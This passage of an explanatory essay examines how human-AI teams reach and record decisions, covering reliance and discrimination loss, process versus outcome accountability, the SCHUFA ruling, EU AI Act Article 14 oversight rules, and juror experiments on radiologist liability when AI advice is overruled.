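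The dilemma need not be rare. Suppose each member is right about each premise 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. When both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to an operation in 80.3 percent of cases and voting on the conclusion in 70.5 percent, so the two procedures give different decisions in about one case in ten. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises leads to a mistaken decision to operate in 9.3 percent of cases and voting on the conclusion in 6.9 percent. Neither procedure is always better, so a hospital has to consider which error is worse.

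The team could not detect faulty reasoning from the result either. Suppose the lesion is malignant but the patient is too weak for surgery. A direct vote gives the right decision, two to one, although both doctors misjudged his strength. Unless someone recorded the votes on each premise, the doctors may never learn of their mistake and could repeat it with the next patient.

### What the team has to record

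To study how a team reached its decision, researchers need at least four things:

- each member's initial opinion, recorded before that member sees any other
- the order in which members saw each other's answers and the AI's
- every change of opinion, including changes in confidence
- the reasons that members gave at the time.

A record of members' initial opinions and the order in which they gave them shows whether those who agreed had judged the case separately. A record of who changed their answer and why helps to distinguish members who learned a new fact from those who gave in. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the main finding of the COMPAS experiment, that groups followed the AI much more often than individuals did, although both were about equally accurate.

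Reasons are more useful if they include what would change the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes software that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It outputs the decision with the logical steps behind it, the assumptions it made and the conditions that would reverse the result. A doctor could write something similar: "Operate, assuming that the spot is new. An old photograph showing the same spot would change my mind." A colleague can check this without knowing how the operation turned out. The software has one advantage over the doctor because it is a logic program and derives its decision from the recorded steps, whereas a doctor can decide on a hunch and think of reasons afterwards.

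Asking members later is a poor way to find out how well a decision was reached. For *Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Teams*, Schirmer, Fußwinkel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 461 employees in Germany in November 2023. Each recalled one team decision and rated it on six criteria: a clear definition of the problem, clear values and trade-offs, creative options, reliable information, a comprehensible choice and willingness to carry it out. These ratings strongly predicted how successful the same person thought the decision had been.

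Outcome bias could produce this result even if process made no difference, because people who know that a decision turned out well may remember the discussion as better than it was. The survey also found that employees who had used AI in team decisions rated the process more highly and trusted AI more. This doesn't show that the AI improved the process, since people who already liked AI may have been more likely to use it.

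### Separating two ways of using advice badly

Researchers who record the initial opinions can also distinguish unsound choices from unlucky ones. Hit and false alarm rates can't do this, because they depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's initial answer and the AI's.

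In the earlier examples, the doctor is right in 70 percent of cases and the AI in 80 percent. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 56 and they disagree in 38. Suppose 20 of the disagreements involve clear photographs, and the AI is right in 18 of these. The other 18 involve blurred photographs, and the doctor is right in 12 of them.

| How the team settles disagreements | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always use the doctor's initial answer | 70% |
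| Always use the AI's answer | 80% |
| Use the AI's for clear photographs and the doctor's for blurred ones | 86% |

If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the best anyone can achieve is 86 percent accuracy. Even someone who makes the best available choice every time accepts wrong advice twice and rejects right advice six times, and these choices count as eight errors under the usual measures.

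Two real doctors, Dr Adams and Dr Baker, lose accuracy for different reasons. Dr Adams follows the AI in only 10 of the 38 disagreements, all with clear photographs, and is right in 78 percent of all cases. Dr Adams loses eight points by following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Dr Baker follows it in 20 disagreements, the ideal number, but picks them at random and is right in about 75 percent of all cases. Dr Baker loses about 11 points by following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Dr Adams should follow the AI more often, whereas Dr Baker needs to learn that blurred photographs mislead it.

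Most people have some of each problem. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at the person's rate) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate − actual score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the best possible score minus the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. In the example, it is six points (86 − 80). Dividing by the possible gain allows comparisons between experiments with different tasks.

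Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered law school admission questions, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

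In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so similar results had again come from different processes.

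Guo and colleagues' method has weaknesses too. When nearly every case is unique, researchers can't know how often the AI would be right on identical cases. The main analysis therefore treats the right answer to each case as if the available information had revealed it. This relies on hindsight and probably exaggerates how much better people could have done, though Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. The method also works only for choices between two answers, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who settles on a number between her own and the AI's.

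### The case for judging by results

Outcomes are still the best test of a process over many cases. The only reason to call one process in the earlier example better was that it was right 80 percent of the time. A hospital that studies its procedures but never checks its diagnoses could follow a thorough, well-documented process for years while getting wrong answers.

Management researchers distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached them. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) set out the arguments for each in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Process accountability seems fairer, since people control their methods but not their luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that pressure for results makes people look for better methods, while process checks can turn into "bureaucratic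 rituals" that mostly provide excuses for failure.

If a hospital makes doctors justify every decision to overrule its AI system, the justification could easily become a ritual, because doctors will soon learn which sentence the reviewers accept. A chatbot can also write a careful-looking justification for either decision in seconds, so a well-written justification is weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be.

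Patil and colleagues note that most laboratory experiments favour process accountability, but doubt that the results apply to real organisations. Participants in experiments usually don't know which methods their evaluators prefer, so they think broadly in order to defend themselves. Employees often know exactly what their evaluators want and can conform to it.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test, which ran for ten months. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability in a tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They measured errors with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The table shows the scores after averaging the forecasts within each condition.

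| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.297 |
| Process only | 0.330 |

Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful each written justification was. The other half counted activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, clicking on news stories and including links. But clicking on more stories doesn't necessarily improve a forecast, so forecasters could get a good process score without forecasting well. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a different version of process accountability might have done better. The comparison also favours outcome accountability in one respect, because it judges everyone on accuracy, the standard that only some of them were told to meet.

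Process accountability, which required forecasters to explain themselves, led them to write justifications that did more to improve other people's forecasts. This matters for a team because its members need to learn from each other. Forecasters who were accountable for both accuracy and process did fairly well on both counts.

Whether process or outcome accountability works better may depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) that process accountability improved judgments on fairly simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no overall difference, but outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks and process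 accountability did better by 0.96 on simple ones.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor. Only three of the nine experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely within both groups. The nine include the forecasting tournament and one of de Langhe and colleagues' studies, so the analysis does not independently support either. The participant numbers in its table add up to 1,362, not the 1,080 the paper reports, apparently because one row repeats another's figures. Process accountability may also sometimes have no effect, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

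A human-AI team should use results over hundreds of cases to choose its process, and judge a single decision by the record of what members knew at the time. A hospital should not punish a doctor for one missed cancer if her decision was sound, but it should change its procedure if doctors who follow it keep missing cancers.

### Decisions with no correct answer

For some decisions, no result could prove that the team chose correctly. Suppose two patients need the same operation equally urgently and the hospital has one place left this week. If both recover, this doesn't show that the team picked the right one to go first. The patient who waited can still reasonably ask whether the team treated them both fairly.

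Neither consensus nor accuracy shows that a decision was reached fairly. A team choosing between two patients could agree unanimously on the one who argued more persuasively, which would be unfair to the other. Drawing lots would be fairer, although it would ignore every member's opinion. In such cases, whether the decision is acceptable depends partly on the process, and people tend to react especially badly to an unfavourable decision if they also think the procedure was unfair.

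Researchers can still test for one kind of unfairness without knowing the right answer, by changing a detail that should not matter. For example, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people who were not parole experts decided whether to grant prisoners parole with no AI, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and an explanation about fairness. The prisoners' profiles varied by sex, ethnicity and reoffending, giving eight combinations, or 16 when the AI could recommend either answer. If someone grants parole to one prisoner and denies it to another who differs only in ethnicity, the two decisions are inconsistent whatever the right answer was. As the title indicates, the explanations made decisions fairer.

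Passing such a test is not enough, because someone who denies parole to everyone would pass it. The team also has to decide which differences should matter, after hearing from the people affected. Outcomes are still relevant, but only across many cases. If patients from one neighbourhood keep ending up at the back of the queue, the hospital should look for a flaw in its procedure, even if each decision seemed reasonable.

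## When a human's final say is a real decision

Suppose a doctor has the final say on every skin lesion and approves the AI system's answer in 96 cases out of 100. Under the hospital's rules, she made all 100 decisions, but people disagree about whether she really did.

On one view, a human's final say is a real decision if she has the authority to overrule the AI. The doctor could have done so in any of these cases, she knew this, and she signed. Similarly, a minister who signs an order that officials drafted is responsible for it, even if she read only the summary.

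On the other view, the right to overrule the AI means little unless the person can use it. The doctor needs time to examine the case, information besides the AI's answer, enough competence to spot a mistake, and the freedom to disagree without risking her career. Without these, the decision is formally hers, but the AI's output determines it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar split between formal and real authority within companies. A manager who has the right to decide but little information will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

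Part of this disagreement is about why the human is there. Nominal authority may be enough if the hospital wants someone to be accountable for the decision, but it is useless for catching the AI's mistakes, because a doctor who approves everything catches none.

### What an agreement rate can't show

The doctor's 96 percent fits both careful checking and carelessness. Suppose the AI is right 95 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and compare three doctors:

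| How the doctor uses her final call | Agrees with the AI | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 0.5% of its right answers | 96% | 98% |
| Overrules 4% of its answers at random | 96% | 91.4% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 95% |

Agreement rates alone would not show which doctor was careful and which overruled the AI at random. The random doctor also does worse than the one who approves every recommendation without looking, so a hospital that set a quota for overruling the AI to prevent automatic approval could easily make its decisions worse.

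As AI systems improve, it gets harder to tell from agreement rates whether a human is really deciding or approving automatically. A perfect overseer of a system that is right 99 percent of the time would agree with it 99 percent of the time, only slightly less often than someone who approved everything.

A change in the agreement rate is more informative than its level. If a faulty update cut the AI's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent, the careful doctor's agreement rate would fall from 96 to about 89 percent, while the rate for the doctor who approves everything would stay at 100 percent.

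### Better evidence

A hospital can test whether a doctor checks the AI's answers without waiting for a faulty update. It can mix in old cases with known diagnoses and attach a wrong AI answer to some of them. A doctor who normally catches half of the AI's errors would miss five in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so five straight misses are good evidence that she isn't checking. Without planted errors, a 95 percent accurate AI would take about 100 cases to make five mistakes, and someone would have to find the right answer to each case.

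Some of the old cases should have correct AI answers, because a doctor who rejected every answer would catch every planted error. The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones, since catching an absurd error takes little attention. Doctors who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which spoils the measurement but may be good for patients.

The time a person takes to decide is weaker evidence of whether the decision is real. Nobody can read a forty-page file in five seconds, so very fast approvals are suspicious. But the reviewers in the Aberdeen breast screening study spent less than half a minute on most of the AI's extra flags, and they usually had a reason for dismissing them. A slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

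If the doctor records an initial opinion before seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can count how often she switches to that answer when it differs from hers. A doctor who always switches has no effect on any decision. She may still have thought about it, since always deferring to a more accurate AI can be the best policy, but the hospital is then paying for an opinion it never uses.

None of these measures shows whether she was free to disagree. To find out, an investigator would have to look at what happened to doctors who overruled the AI. If they needed a manager's permission, or had to write a justification that wasn't required of doctors who followed the AI, a high agreement rate may reflect the extra work of disagreeing.

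### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether a computed score can itself be a decision when another organisation formally has the last word. The case is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and withheld which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

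The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the score was only advice to the lender, SCHUFA had made no decision and the article did not cover its scoring.

The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected applicants significantly because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

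The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to applicants such as OQ under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to, but it generally could not, because it doesn't have the information.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

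"In almost all cases" describes how often a bank's decisions agree with the score. The rate could be that high even if staff carefully checked every low score and found it justified. This did not matter to the Court, which considered the score's effect on the applicant, not how hard a loan officer had thought. The ruling therefore rejects the idea that a score is mere advice just because someone else formally has the last word, but it doesn't give a test for whether that last word was a real decision.

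The ruling also leaves room for argument in other cases. The Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so a lender elsewhere could try to show that it uses them differently (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court set no percentage above which a score becomes decisive. Its point about the loophole also depended on the score and the refusal coming from different organisations, which isn't the case when a bank or hospital runs its own AI system.

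### An AI system with a formal vote

An AI system on a company board in Kazakhstan may have formal power but little influence, whereas SCHUFA's score had great influence but no formal power. Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that it had made the system, called SKAI, an independent director with voting rights. The fund's website lists SKAI as a board member alongside seven people, including the prime minister.

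Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the fund's account of SKAI's first meeting, mentions no vote. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent in a year, which didn't require a seat on the board. If a proposal needs five of the eight votes, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when exactly four of the seven people are in favour.

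The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would still make the decisions and would also write SKAI's prompts, which he expected to stay secret. If he is right, SKAI's vote may in effect belong to whoever writes those prompts, and that person would influence the board without having to defend that influence there.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to make human authority real by regulating the conditions under which people use it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Suppliers must provide them in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

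- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

This covers much of what the second view requires, but it doesn't mention time. A doctor with a clear display, good training and an override button still can't check a case properly in ten seconds. And people who stay aware of over-reliance can still rely too much on the system. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

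How strict it is will therefore depend on how regulators test for compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the override button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right moments requires a test like the planted errors described above.

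Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it.

This is a unanimity rule, so it reduces false confirmations but rejects more true matches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and correctly confirms 90 percent of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm 4 percent of the false matches and 81 percent of the true ones. If the second checker copies the first checker's answer half the time, false confirmations rise to 12 percent. Real checkers probably fall somewhere between independence and copying, since they look at the same blurred picture and both know that the system has declared a match. The Act's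 recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow the two checkers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in Section 2. For AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, the duties start in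 2028.

### What happens to a doctor who overrules the AI

A doctor's freedom to disagree depends partly on what she expects to happen if she is wrong. Real lawsuits are slow and often end in private settlements, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest and whose patient was suing. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The results for the brain bleed were:

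| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Some of the extra blame in the last row is reasonable. If a program found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, so missing it looks more careless. But a program that flags half of all scans will flag most of the bleeds, and a radiologist who dismisses one of its many warnings isn't necessarily careless. Jurors need the AI's error rates to tell these situations apart. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is perfect and judge radiologists less harshly once they learn that it isn't.

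*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by the same group, tested whether the radiologist's procedure makes a difference. In the study, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

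The 22-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50%" more likely to blame the radiologist after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41 percent. The experiment also can't show whether jurors cared that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer or just that the radiologist had looked twice.

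Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues that such verdicts push radiologists to agree with the AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients. The incentive is lopsided, since a radiologist who follows a false alarm is unlikely to face a lawsuit like this one. Even so, radiologists in the Stockholm screening trial recalled fewer than 5 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged. They decided those cases together, which may have made it easier to overrule the AI.

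### Accepting or rejecting a treatment

The penalty for rejecting advice may also depend on what the AI recommended. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

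Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, her physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
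| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' third rating, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

All three groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Rejecting standard advice departs from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice, so the harsher judgment can't be attributed to disagreeing with the AI alone. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, judgments of physicians who accepted it and those who rejected it did not differ significantly. The effects were modest, and even the lowest average rating was on the favourable side of the scale.

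Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians may use their own judgment about unusual advice without extra legal risk. Laypeople's ratings support this well, but physicians' ratings support it only weakly. Physicians imposed a penalty of 0.72 points for rejecting standard advice, and given the margin of error, their penalty for rejecting unusual advice could have been as large as 0.75. Their ratings are also consistent with a simple preference for colleagues who followed the AI, whatever it recommended. If court-appointed experts think this way, German doctors have less freedom to disagree with the AI than the paper's conclusion suggests.

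### Blame without better decisions

Critics of human oversight argue that it can shift blame without improving decisions. Suppose a hospital assigns one doctor to approve 400 AI outputs in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. When the AI misses a cancer, the manufacturer can say that a doctor made the final decision, and the hospital can say that its policy required her to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The doctor takes the blame for a system she barely controls, and the people who could fix it have less reason to do so.

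In both versions of the follow-up experiment on radiologists, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm, but the second reading cut the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist from three quarters to about half. A hospital could introduce double reading just to reduce the blame its radiologists face. Double reading may also help patients, since it preserves an opinion formed without the AI, but the jurors' answers don't show whether it does.

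Defenders reply that a named person is worth having even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate, because patients have someone to question. She may also be the only person in the hospital with a motive to refuse a workload of 400 cases a day, because she risks being blamed.

I find this reply convincing only where the named person can explain the decision. OQ could have asked her lender why it refused the loan, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. A loan officer who can only repeat the score can listen to her complaint but can't explain the refusal.

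A human who reviews contested decisions may be more useful than one who approves everything. If 2 percent of the 400 people contest the result, the reviewer has eight cases and an hour for each, enough to ask for missing documents and look for errors in the data. Reviewing only contested decisions suits loans, because applicants know when a lender has turned them down. It works badly for missed cancers, because a patient who hears that her lesion is harmless has no reason to contest the result until the cancer has spread, so somebody has to check the AI's answer before she goes home.
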